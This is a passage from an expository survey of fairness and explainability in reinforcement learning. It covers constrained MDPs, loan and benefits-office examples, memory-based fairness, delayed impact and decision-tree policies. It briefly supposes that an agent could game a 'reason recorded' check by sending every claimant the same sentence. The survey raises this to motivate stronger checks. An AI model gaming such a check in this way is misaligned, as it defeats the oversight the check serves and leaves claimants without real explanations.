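Averaging two fair policies can then produce an unfair one. Suppose half the office's branches wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims from each group, and each branch receives 100 valid claims a month from each group. The other branches wrongly refuse 30% from each group, and so many people in group B have given up on them that each receives 100 valid claims a month from group A but only 50 from group B. Every branch has a gap of zero between the groups. But one branch of each kind together wrongly refuse 40 of 200 valid claims from group A (20%) and 25 of 150 from group B (about 17%). Paternain and colleagues' proof that the duality gap is zero relies on averaging, so it doesn't cover rates like these.

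A cap on one group's rate is still linear, because N_A/V_A ≤ d is the same as N_A − d V_A ≤ 0. Two rates are within ε of each other exactly when both are within ε/2 of some common level c. For a given c, this gives four linear limits, so the office can solve the linear program for a series of values of c and keep the best policy.

### A simulated bank

Wen and colleagues tested their approach on simulated loans to see what happens when a fairness constraint ignores the later effects of each decision. Earlier research had found that such constraints can harm the people they are supposed to protect. In the simulation, the bank's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying rises after each repaid loan and falls after each default or refusal. A refusal lowers it because someone without a bank loan may have to borrow at a higher price. The bank's reward is its expected profit minus an allowance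 for risk, and an applicant's outcome is 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal. They fitted the starting distributions to US credit scores, with white applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority, about whom the bank starts with less information.

The state space is infinite, so they couldn't solve the linear program. Their algorithm draws a batch of candidate policies at random and estimates each one's gap and reward by simulation. If too few candidates are within the limit, it favours those with the smallest gaps. Otherwise, it keeps the candidates within the limit that have the highest rewards and draws the next batch near them. It targets a gap slightly below the limit because the estimates contain errors.

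They compared it with a policy that ignores race and has no fairness limit, one whose fairness limit ignores the later effects of decisions, and one that offers everyone a loan with the same probability. They limited the gap between groups to 0.1, first among all applicants and then among qualified applicants only.

| Policy | Reward, all applicants | Gap | Reward, qualified only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
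| No limit, race ignored | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Limit ignores later effects | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Limit includes later effects | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Same probability for everyone | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Reducing the gap from 0.42 to 0.10 lowered the bank's reward by about 0.3%, while removing the gap by treating everyone identically lowered it by about 4%. Most of the reduction in the gap came from simply having a limit. Accounting for later effects reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.10, but the limit was not met without this further reduction. These numbers depend on how much harm a refusal does, a value that Wen and colleagues chose by hand because they had no data on how applicants' finances change over time.

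Withholding race did not narrow the gap here, because the credit history already contained everything the bank needed to maximise its reward. In the COMPAS data, however, withholding race had narrowed the gap more than the other two methods did.

### Several tasks at once

An office that pays both groups equally often might still answer one group's letters much faster. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the gap on each task separately. They train one policy for each group and update the policies in turn, treating the other group's return as fixed. If group B currently earns 50 on a task and the limit is 5, group A's policy must earn between 45 and 55. With two groups, each task adds two such bounds. Song and colleagues acknowledge that updating one policy at a time may miss the best combination of policies. Separate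 policies would also mean openly applying different rules to A and B, which a public office may not be allowed to do.

The first experiment used RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent moves along a row of seven states and tries to reach the right-hand end. The two groups' agents move according to different probabilities. One task rewards reaching the end and the other rewards passing the third state, so doing well on one should help with the other. The baseline, an earlier algorithm that limits the gap on the first task only, kept that gap small but had a large one on the second task. The new algorithm avoided significant violations of the limit on both.

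In the second experiment, the groups were simulated robots with different bodies, such as an ant and a humanoid, and the tasks were running forwards and backwards. To give the baseline a better chance, Song and colleagues alternated its single limit between the tasks. Each figure below is the larger of the two tasks' gaps between groups, in units of return.

| Groups | Alternating limit | Limits on both tasks |
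|---|---|---|
| Ant and humanoid | 406 | 336 |
| Hopper and humanoid | 469 | 238 |
| Hopper and half-cheetah, high gravity | 856 | 589 |
| Half-cheetah, normal and high gravity | 310 | 219 |
| Half-cheetah, normal and large feet | 392 | 166 |
| Hopper and half-cheetah, high friction | 805 | 488 |

Limiting the gap on both tasks reduced it by 17% to 58%, but even the best pair remained 166 points apart. Song and colleagues describe the loss of return as not significant, but they plot the returns without giving figures for the loss. The experiments show that fairness on one task doesn't carry over to another, even a closely related one. They provide little evidence about what would be lost by treating groups of people equally.

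### Many overlapping groups

Fairness on single attributes doesn't guarantee fairness on combinations of them either. Suppose the office pays 80% of claims from young people in group A and old people in group B, but only 40% from old people in A and young people in B. If the four combinations are equally common, the office pays 60% of claims from A, from B, from the young and from the old. The gaps between A and B and between young and old are both zero, but old people in A and young people in B, who make up half of all claimants, are half as likely to be paid as the rest.

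Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and limiting the gap between every pair would take over a million linear limits. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) instead guarantees each group a minimum reward, which takes only one limit per group. Its algorithm also avoids listing the groups. A "regulator" searches for the group furthest below the minimum and puts extra weight on its reward, much as a Lagrange multiplier would. A "learner" then finds the best policy for the new weights. The result is a random mixture of all the policies the learner found.

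The search can be efficient when the groups are combinations of simple attributes. The version that Eaton and colleagues used in their experiment is easier to program but is only guaranteed to converge eventually. A mixture of policies can also meet the minimum on average while some of its policies fall well short. To address this, Eaton and colleagues count only shortfalls, so a surplus under one policy can't cancel a shortfall under another.

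They tested the method on a small network in which an agent moves from node to node. They divided the nodes into three groups by number of connections, and each step the agent took in a group earned that group 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Without a fairness rule, the best policy moves to one of the best-connected nodes and stays there, earning close to 0.3 per step. When the rule required an average of at least 0.04 per step for each group, all three reached that minimum within a few iterations. Eaton and colleagues show the lost return only in a plot, but the rewards imply a lower bound on the loss. The agent must spend at least 40% of its time in the poorest group and 20% in the middle one, so it can't earn more than 0.2 per step, a loss of about a third. The three groups didn't overlap, so the experiment doesn't test the method on overlapping groups, the case that motivated it.

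The guarantee also applies to a group's total reward, regardless of the group's size. One group contained a single node, which the agent had to visit far more often than any other node. With a thousand combinations of attributes, many groups would be tiny, and guaranteeing each the same minimum could greatly reduce the reward for everyone else. The method allows a different minimum for each group, but someone has to choose these minimums.

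### When equality makes both groups worse off

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and the outcome is the share of valid claims the office pays on time. The reward is the average outcome for the two groups, and the office is considering three policies. The online policy assigns nearly all staff to web claims, which group A finds easier to use. The phone policy moves some of those staff to a helpline. The lottery policy pays a random 40% of valid claims.

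| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.650 |
| Phone | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| Lottery | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 |

Without a limit, the office chooses the online policy. With a limit of 0.05, it chooses the phone policy, which helps group B at group A's expense. A limit of 0 leaves only the lottery, and both groups do worse than under the phone policy. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mixing policies doesn't help at a limit of 0, because any mixture that includes the online or phone policy leaves group A ahead.

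The office could get a warning from the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how quickly the average falls as the limit on the gap tightens. Between limits of 0.30 and 0.05, where the best policy mixes online and phone, closing the gap by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.3 points. Below 0.05, where it mixes phone and lottery, each further point lowers the average by 3.5 points. But an auditor who sees only the gap would rate the lottery as the fairest of the three. The health-subsidy simulation by Balakrishnan and colleagues had the same problem, since most of their fairness definitions led the government to subsidise nobody.

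One response is to build fairness into the objective with a welfare function, which combines everyone's outcomes into a single score. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of welfare functions that treat people impartially and favour transfers from the better-off to the worse-off. These functions also satisfy an efficiency condition, which requires a policy that everyone prefers to score higher. Giving everyone something therefore scores higher than giving no one anything.

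For two groups, one such function gives weight w to the worse-off group and 1 − w to the other. The online policy scores 0.8 − 0.3w, the phone policy 0.6 − 0.05w and the lottery 0.4. The phone policy wins once w exceeds 0.8, and the lottery never wins. If w is at least one half, this is still a linear program: the office maximises

(1 − w)(J_A + J_B) + (2w − 1)t, subject to t ≤ J_A and t ≤ J_B,

where the extra variable t ends up equal to the worse-off group's outcome. The drawback is the same as with fixed penalties: a weight of 0.8 doesn't promise any particular result to anyone.

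A guaranteed minimum is easier to check. Eaton and colleagues argue that making the worst-off group as well off as possible is better for every group than any equal outcome. If some policy gives every group exactly 0.4, the policy with the highest minimum gives the worst-off group at least 0.4, and therefore every other group too. This shows that no group does worse, though some may do no better. In the office, the highest possible minimum is 0.55, under the phone policy. But if the office guarantees a minimum of only 0.5, it can keep the online policy and its gap of 0.30.

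A third approach is to protect whoever does best. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) applies it to treating high blood pressure. Chen and Marrero sort patients by cardiovascular risk, so that the algorithm doesn't compare a 45-year-old with a mild condition to an 80-year-old with several illnesses. In each risk group, they first train without any fairness rule and take the patient with the highest expected benefit as the reference. They then penalise differences between patients' whole distributions of outcomes, and a further step pulls the other patients' estimates towards the reference patient's, whose own results must not get worse. They report that their method produced more healthy years of life than the other reinforcement learning methods they tested, and did so more consistently.

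This works best when helping one person takes nothing away from another. Each patient in their model has a separate decision process, but the office's claimants share staff. Requiring group A to keep its 0.80 rules out both the phone policy and the lottery, so group B stays at 0.50.

The gap limit still has some merit, because group B's members may reasonably object to the online policy when the same office pays 80% of A's claims, even if 50% would be acceptable on its own. A welfare function or a minimum doesn't account for this objection unless somebody includes it in u. So the disagreement is largely about whether inequality is wrong in itself or only a sign that somebody is doing badly.

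The office could combine a gap limit with a minimum. A limit of 0.05 and a minimum of 0.5 would select the phone policy. If someone later tightened the limit to 0, no policy would meet both requirements, so the office would notice the conflict during training instead of ending up with a lottery.

### Choosing what to equalise

Balakrishnan and colleagues' framework, SCALES, translates common principles of fairness into parts of a CMDP. Some principles change the reward, some limit a quantity that the office can compute from its records, and some limit a causal effect. A causal effect is the expected change in an outcome if one could change a person's group and leave everything that doesn't depend on it alone. This can differ from the group gap. If members of B happen to be younger and the office pays young people less often, there is a gap even if group membership has no effect. For the benefits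 office, part of the translation looks like this:

| Principle | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| Group outcome fairness | A limit on the total effect of group membership on people's benefits |
| Group procedural fairness | A limit on its total effect on the office's decisions |
| Path-specific procedural fairness | A limit on its direct effect on decisions only |
| Luck egalitarianism | A one-sided limit that applies only when membership makes people worse off |
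| Equity theory | A limit on differences in benefit relative to contribution |
| Maximin | No limit; the reward becomes the worst-off person's outcome |

Calculating the causal effects requires a model of what influences what, and Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the model includes every common cause. In a benefits office, people could easily dispute that assumption.

Translating a fairness principle into a constraint makes it precise but doesn't establish that it is the right principle. Reuel and Ma describe a definition under which an algorithm is fair if it never favours one action over another that has a higher long-term reward. Wen and colleagues point out that the best unconstrained policy always meets this definition. A bank that maximises its reward therefore counts as fair, even with a gap of 0.42 between majority and minority applicants. The same bank is badly unfair if the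 standard is equal offers, and more data about the loans wouldn't settle which standard to use.

Technical choices, such as which causal paths to limit, can also depend on an unstated judgement of this kind. One definition that Wen and colleagues adapt lets a bank consider income even when race affects income. If an applicant has a lower income because she lost a job to past discrimination, this definition doesn't require the bank to make up for it.

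## Fairness at every step and over a history of decisions

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in a paper also called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the rule that a reward-maximising bank always satisfies: never favour an action over one with a higher long-term reward. The rule is easy to follow for a bank that already knows which actions are best, but Jabbari and colleagues apply it to an agent that is still learning, which makes it much harder to follow.

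### Never favouring the worse action

Let Q*(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A learner is fair in this sense if, whenever Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a′), it is at least as likely to choose a as a′. With high probability, this must hold in every state and every round. Two equally good actions must therefore be equally likely to be chosen. An optimal policy that chooses uniformly among the best actions is fair, because it never chooses a worse one.

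A learner doesn't know Q*, so it can't do this. Suppose there are 21 states in a row, and in each one the learner can step right or go back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last reward is 0.5, the two actions are equally good everywhere. If it is 1, stepping right is better. The learner can't tell which is true until it reaches the last state, so until then fairness requires it to choose each action with equal probability. Reaching the last state takes twenty steps right in a row, which would take about 2.1 million steps on average. Without the fairness constraint, a learner could get there in twenty. Each extra state roughly doubles the expected time, so it grows exponentially with the number of states.

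Jabbari and colleagues try two ways of relaxing the rule. The first lets the probability of a worse action exceed that of a better one by up to α. With α = 0.1, the learner may step right 55% of the time, and the walk still takes about 346,000 steps. The second lets the learner favour a worse action if its long-term reward is lower by no more than α. This second version works much better because discounting shrinks distant rewards until they can't make a difference of α. The learner then has to explore only a limited distance from each state, however many states there are.

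Their algorithm, Fair-E³, takes random walks of limited length from each unfamiliar state until it can estimate the value of every action there. In familiar states, it rules out the clearly worse actions. It then uses the remaining actions to head for an unfamiliar state if it is likely enough to reach one soon, and otherwise to collect reward. The time it needs is polynomial in the number of states but far from practical, because it includes a factor of k^(1/(1−γ)) for k actions. With two actions, that factor is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that some exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ) is unavoidable.

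The agent should be fair even while it learns, because learning can take a long time or never stop, and an unfair agent would mistreat real people in the meantime. Exempting even a small fraction of decisions could permit discrimination against an equally small group. Jabbari and colleagues admit that their rule is minimal. An employer could comply with it while favouring applicants from group A whenever they are better and tossing a coin whenever applicants from group B are better.

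### Equal rates at every step

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, compare groups instead of actions. Their lender makes a series of decisions about each person, and at every step h the policy must satisfy either

P(approve at step h | group A) = P(approve at step h | group B),

which is called demographic parity, or the same equation among people who are qualified at that step, which is called equal opportunity. A limit on the group gap in total outcomes would let the lender approve A's applications in spring and B's in autumn. A limit at every step rules that out.

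The algorithm estimates from past episodes how decisions change people's scores and qualifications, and computes the best policy under those estimates. Because the estimates are uncertain, it allows a small gap at each step and shrinks it as data accumulate. To keep learning, it adds a bonus for decisions it has rarely tried and sets a minimum approval probability for every credit score. That minimum is k^(−1/3) in episode k, so in episode 1,000 every applicant still has at least a 10% chance of approval. Jabbari and colleagues warn that exploration bonuses of this kind often break their rule that a learner must treat actions equally until it has enough evidence of which is better.

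The lender sees a person's score but not whether she is qualified, so it has to treat qualified and unqualified people with the same score alike. Like the ban on reading a claimant's group, this means the problem is no longer a linear program. Such problems can be very hard to solve in general. Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver and stopped it after five minutes.

The lost reward and the average gap both provably shrink roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes. Halving the gap takes about eight times as many episodes, and people in the early episodes face larger gaps. The proof assumes that any state can follow any other with some minimum probability, which means a credit score could jump from the lowest value to the highest in one step.

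They simulated loans using US credit scores for white and Black borrowers, with eight decisions per episode and up to 262,144 episodes. They heavily biased the lender's reward toward one group, where a repaid loan earned nine times as much as in the other and a default cost a ninth as much. At the same reward, their method produced smaller gaps than either a policy without a fairness rule or policies with a fixed penalty on the squared gap. They report this only in plots, and they chose by hand how loans affect later scores.

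Equal rates for groups can also hide a growing inequality inside one of them. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with two popular items and two obscure ones that always recommends one of each. The groups get equal exposure every time, but if one obscure item attracts slightly more clicks, the system will keep choosing it and stop showing the other. Ge and colleagues therefore update the groups as popularity changes, so an obscure item that becomes popular moves to the popular group. They train with CPO under a single limit on the discounted total, so individual recommendation lists can still exceed the per-step limit.

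### Long-run shares

Some requirements can't hold at every moment. A company that wants a diverse workforce can't prevent people from resigning, but it could aim to be diverse on 90% of days. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, express this as a minimum share of time m(s) in each state:

the sum over a of ρ(s,a) ≥ m(s),

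where ρ is now the long-run frequency of each state and action, without discounting. The constraint is linear, so a known environment again gives a linear program. The same form could guarantee service to the low-paying clients of a shared server, by requiring that few of their jobs are waiting most of the time.

Ghalme and colleagues tested a learning algorithm on a problem with three states. Without a constraint, the best policy spent 9.1% of its time in the third state and earned a reward of 0.526 per step. When they required at least 25%, the learned policy approached that share within 20,000 steps, and its reward approached the highest possible under that requirement. Higher minimums lowered the reward further. To ensure that some policy could comply, they propose adding an action that moves the system to a random state, but a company has no such action because it can't replace its staff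 at random.

A long-run share also says nothing about order. The server could neglect a client for months and make up for it later.

### One item, two people, ten rounds

Suppose the office has one item to give to either Alice or Bob in each of ten rounds.

| Method | Alice's chance in each round | Final split | Largest lead on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, winner takes all | 50% | 10–0 | 10 |
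| A coin toss every round | 50% | 5–5 in 24.6% of cases | 1 to 10 |
| Five for Alice, then five for Bob | 100%, then 0% | 5–5 | 5 |
| Alternating, with a coin toss for who starts | 50% | 5–5 | 1 |

The first two methods both satisfy parity at every step, because parity concerns only probabilities. But only 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses (24.6%) give a 5–5 split, and 112 (10.9%) give 8–2 or worse. As the office keeps tossing, each person's share approaches one half, but the average lead grows from about 2.5 items after ten rounds to about 25 after a thousand.

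The state is the same in every round, so a policy based only on the current state has to use the same probabilities each time. A fair coin gives it the best chance of an even split. To alternate, the policy needs a record of who got the last item. An ordinary Markov decision process never requires such a record because its rewards depend only on the current state and action, but here, whether Bob should get the next item depends on what happened before.

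### Adding memory to the state

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) calls fairness requirements that depend on past decisions non-Markovian. In its example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. The other sends 10,000 to each country every month. Under the first plan, the second country waits two months while people fall ill. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, wanted countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

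Their framework has three parts: a measure of how well each person has done so far, a rule for when to check, and a formula that combines the results into a score. The rule for when to check can change the ranking. Suppose that each check subtracts the size of the current lead between Alice and Bob:

| Method | Check after round 10 | Check every two rounds | Check every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss every round (average) | −2.5 | −9.0 | −18.0 |
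| Five for Alice, then five for Bob | 0 | −12 | −25 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish kinds of fairness by when it is checked. Long-term fairness is checked only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness at every step. Bounded fairness is checked after particular events, such as every million vaccines. Giving Alice the first five items is fairer than allocating items by coin toss when fairness is checked only at the end, but less fair when it is checked often.

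These scores don't record who was ahead. If Alice always goes first, she leads after every odd round and Bob never leads. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider formulas that add up each person's advantage over time, so that being ahead later can compensate for having been behind. Under such a formula, Alice and Bob should take turns going first.

To compute a policy, they add a memory m to the state s, with a starting value and a rule for updating it after each action. The agent chooses actions based on the pair (s, m). If the memory stores Alice's lead over Bob, it goes up by one when she gets an item and down by one when he does. The score at each check now depends only on the current pair, so standard algorithms can maximise it. The office could also impose a hard limit by never giving an item to whoever is ahead.

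The choice of memory matters because a larger memory makes the problem larger. Over ten rounds, separate counts for Alice and Bob take 66 possible values, the lead takes 21, and a note of who is next takes two. That note is enough to alternate but not to measure how unfair another policy has been. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track the measure of how people are doing if and only if that measure has finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states could compute it from the history. A count that grows forever does not meet these conditions, but a count over a fixed number of rounds does.

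With a larger state, the agent also needs more experience to learn. The FairQCM algorithm gets more from each experience by reusing it with different memories. If Alice receives an item when the lead is zero, the agent can also work out what would have followed if Bob had been three ahead, because it has the rules for calculating the memory and the score.

They tested FairQCM on a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers, who are not always at the counter. It achieved higher welfare than agents with other forms of memory, including one with a recurrent neural network. It also did best in a lending simulation that scored the difference in the number of loans between two groups. Every method in that simulation reached the bank's 10% profit target. The results are again reported only as plots, without exact figures. FairQCM's memory also had to be designed for each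 task, whereas the recurrent network learned what to remember and still beat some of the other agents.

### How much of the past to keep

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that perfect memory becomes a problem when the process runs for a long time. If each person can gain up to 1 per round, the running total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. They propose to let the past fade:

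Zₜ = γₚ Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is what the person gains in round t and γₚ is a number below 1. The memory Z can never exceed 1/(1−γₚ), which is 100 for γₚ = 0.99, however long the process runs. At that setting, an old benefit loses half its weight after about 69 rounds.

In Kumar and Yeoh's simulation, an agent gave two items per round to two of ten people. Two of the ten always had high needs and so tended to benefit most from an item, which gave the agent an incentive to favour them. With full memory, the agent learned to share fairly over episodes of up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading memory still learned to share fairly. The best setting for the fading depended on how the simulation measured welfare, but 0.99 worked well for both measures tested.

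All the agents trained for a million rounds, which is only 100 episodes at the longest length, so the failure of full memory shows that it is hard to learn with, not that it can't work. The experiment also compared only running totals, fading totals and no memory. Storing each person's lead over the worst-off, as one agent in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments does, might avoid much of the growth, because these leads stay small when the agent shares fairly.

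Forgetting also changes what people are owed. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and gets every item, and then Bob joins. If the office always favours whoever has the lower total, full memory gives Bob the next ten items. With γₚ = 0.9, he gets five in a row before Alice gets another. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that giving him ten could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was away. But if Bob had been there all along and the office had wrongly refused him ten times, the same formula would give him only part of what he was owed. Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people care less about distant events, which may explain why people would tolerate the formula but doesn't show that they should. Kumar and Yeoh accept that full memory suits areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities matter.

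### When equal decisions change the population

Decisions also affect what people can qualify for later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed that common fairness rules can harm a group even when maximising the institution's own objective would not. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) explains that they measured impact as the expected change in a group's average score, and names demographic parity as a rule that can lower that average.

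For example, suppose a bank has 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Safe applicants make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Safe applicants repay 90% of the time and risky ones 40%. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 10 points, while a default costs the bank 3 and lowers the score by 20. On average, a safe loan earns 0.6 and raises the score by 7 points, while a risky loan loses 1.4 and lowers it by 8.

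Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends only to safe applicants. If approval rates must be equal, it makes 40 risky loans in group B, which costs 56, because turning away 160 safe applicants in group A instead would cost 96.

| Rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | Average score change, A | Average score change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | +5.6 | +2.8 |
| Equal approval rates | 80% | 80% | +5.6 | −0.4 |
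| Equal rates, and B's average may not fall | 75% | 75% | +5.25 | 0 |
| The score gap may not widen | 40% | 40% | +2.8 | +2.8 |

Equal approval rates make the score gap grow by 6 points instead of 2.8. Next year, group B will apply with lower scores than it has now. The expected score change is linear in ρ, so the bank could constrain it directly, but would have to choose which change to limit. Preventing B's average from falling still lets the gap grow by 5.25 points. Forbidding any widening of the gap holds group A back without raising anyone's score in group B.

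Liu and colleagues found that measurement error can make fairness rules more beneficial. If the 40 extra borrowers looked risky but in fact repay 80% of the time, equal approval raises B's average by 4.4 points.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) treats delayed impact as one case of a wider problem, in which deploying a model changes the population it makes predictions about. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present a classifier-training algorithm that limits the delayed impact itself. They prove that its probability of returning an unfair classifier stays below a tolerance the user chooses.

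Reinforcement learning can optimize for outcomes beyond one round of decisions, but that doesn't by itself protect group B. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the harm comes from a mismatch between what the institution is rewarded for and what is good for people, and that parity at every step doesn't remove it. Even a constraint that accounts for later effects, such as the one in Wen and colleagues' loan simulation, can depend on a guess about how much harm a refusal does.

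Such guesses can change which rule looks fair. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 5 points instead of 20, even a risky loan would raise the score by 1 point on average. Equal approval rates would then raise B's average score by 3.8 points instead of 3.4, and the gap would grow more slowly than with no rule.

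## Explainability as a restriction on the policy or on its training

The bank in the loan example could assign each decision a number for the harm of a default, though it had to guess that number. Explainability rarely fits this form, because whether a refusal can be explained depends on the policy that produced it. Suppose the benefits office has two policies that make the same decision on every claim. One is a list of ten rules and the other is a neural network with a million parameters. Both have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same return and expected costs, so no limit on an expected cost can rule out the network and allow the list.

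The office could still attach a cost of 1 to every refusal that lacks a recorded reason. But an agent could avoid that cost by sending every claimant the same sentence, because the check is only that some reason exists. To require more, the office has to accept only policies that people can read, score the agent on how closely its behavior matches what people expect, or restrict how it trains the agent.

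### Trees small enough to read

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state. The first question in the office's tree might be whether the file is complete, and the next whether the claim is for more than £500. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which is the action to take. In a tree of depth 3, each path has at most three questions, so the whole tree has at most seven questions and eight leaves.

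Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compute the best tree of a given depth when the transition probabilities are known. They start from the linear program over the occupancy measure ρ and add the tree to it. For each question, the program picks one feature of the state and one threshold. These choices determine which leaf each state reaches, and the program picks one action for each leaf. A new variable π(s,a) is 1 if the tree takes action a in state s, and 0 if it doesn't. The tree and the occupancy measure are then connected by

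ρ(s,a) ≤ π(s,a).

This constraint forces an entry of ρ to be 0 if the tree doesn't take that action in that state. Otherwise, it limits the entry to 1, which no entry can exceed anyway. (Vos and Verwer don't scale ρ to add up to 1, so they multiply π by 1/(1−γ).) Because some variables must be 0 or 1, the problem is an integer program, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with its size.

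Since ρ is still in the program, the office could add other linear limits, such as the cap on wrongly refused claims. But each leaf has a single action, so the tree can't randomise. In the earlier example of identical claims, where caseworkers had to decide at least 30%, a tree would have to refer every claim and would earn 0.4 per claim instead of 0.82. If the state included the claim number, the tree could do better by referring only claims whose number ends in 0, 1 or 2. Anyone can read that rule, but it selects claims for a reason unrelated to the claimant.

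Vos and Verwer tested trees of depth 3 on 13 small tasks, with two hours of computing for each. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1. The trees scored at least 0.92 on eight tasks and between 0.43 and 0.70 on the other five. In a task about moving through a three-dimensional grid, a tree with seven questions did as well as the 68 questions that another method needed to copy the best policy exactly.

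### Why copying a better policy can fail

An older approach is to train a complex policy first and then fit a small tree to its decisions. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this and gives more weight to the states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. Vos and Verwer gave VIPER an optimal policy to imitate and the same limit of three questions as their method. Their method scored higher than VIPER on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and scored lower on two. The table shows some of the larger differences.

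| Task | VIPER | Integer program |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 grid | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 grid | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR, a pattern that is hard for trees | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Tic-tac-toe had by far the most states, 2,424, and two hours weren't enough for the integer program.

In the frozen lake task, the agent crosses a grid with holes and sometimes slips sideways. On the largest grid, the best policy often passes through the right-hand side. VIPER's tree used some of its leaves to copy what the teacher does there, although an agent following the tree never reached that side. The tree then had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

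In the benefits office, too, the best readable policy may not be a simplified version of the best policy. Suppose the agent can ask claimants for more documents, but then needs a different rule for each kind of reply. A large policy handles every reply correctly and earns 1 per claim. A small tree that copies it has room for only half of the replies and earns nothing on the rest, so it averages 0.5. If a referral earns 0.6, the best small tree never asks for documents.

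### Training an agent to ask the questions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) shows how to produce decision trees with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent's policy doesn't receive the claim itself, only a range for each feature, such as the amount claimed. Features are scaled so that every range starts as 0 to 1. The agent can test whether the amount is above 0.5, for example, and if it isn't, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.5. The agent can then run another test or decide the claim. After a decision, the ranges reset for the next claim.

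The agent's choice depends only on the known ranges, so it always does the same thing after the same answers, which makes its policy a tree. A neural network can learn the policy, and a short procedure then writes out the tree by following both answers to every question. The tree matches the trained policy exactly, so the office can discard the network.

Each question carries a small fixed penalty, which discourages large trees but doesn't guarantee any particular size. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) adds a cap on how many questions the agent can ask in a row before it has to decide.

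Kohler and colleagues also found that training often fails, even on very simple tasks. They ran two standard algorithms five times on each of seven tasks that involved sorting 16 points into two classes. A tree of depth 2 can do this perfectly, but neither algorithm found the best tree consistently. The agent has to choose its next question without seeing the point it is classifying, which makes this a much harder kind of problem than an ordinary Markov decision process. They traced the failures mainly to approximation errors in the neural networks. For classification, they could restate the problem so that exact methods solve it, but that doesn't help an office whose decisions today affect the queue tomorrow.

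### Larger problems and larger trees

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) returns to exact optimisation and aims to make it faster. The method estimates how valuable each state is under the current tree, searches for a better tree while holding those values fixed, and repeats. Fixing the values lets the method score each state separately, so several processors can share the work.

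They compared SPOT with Vos and Verwer's program on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, allowing an hour for each. The version of SPOT that started from the older program's five-minute solution did better than that program did in a full hour on five tasks, worse on three and equally well on one. Some of the reported gains are small despite their large percentages. A 506% gain on one task was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, when good trees on other tasks score close to 1. A 1,202% gain on another was a real improvement, from 0.05 to 0.64. On the tiger task, the same version of SPOT scored 0.65 and the older program 0.81.

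Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the best solution if some tree of the allowed kind performs as well as the best unrestricted policy. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where requiring a readable tree makes the policy perform worse, which are the cases where the office would most want a guarantee.

Both of these methods need to know the transition probabilities. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that requirement with DTPO, which learns from experience and fits a new tree after every batch. They compared it with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. This time VIPER had to learn from a trained network instead of a perfect teacher, and it did badly when the network did. In the three-dimensional grid, for example,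 the network and VIPER both earned 0, while DTPO earned 49.

They also varied the number of leaves to see how small a tree could be before it lost performance. These figures come from the best of six runs:

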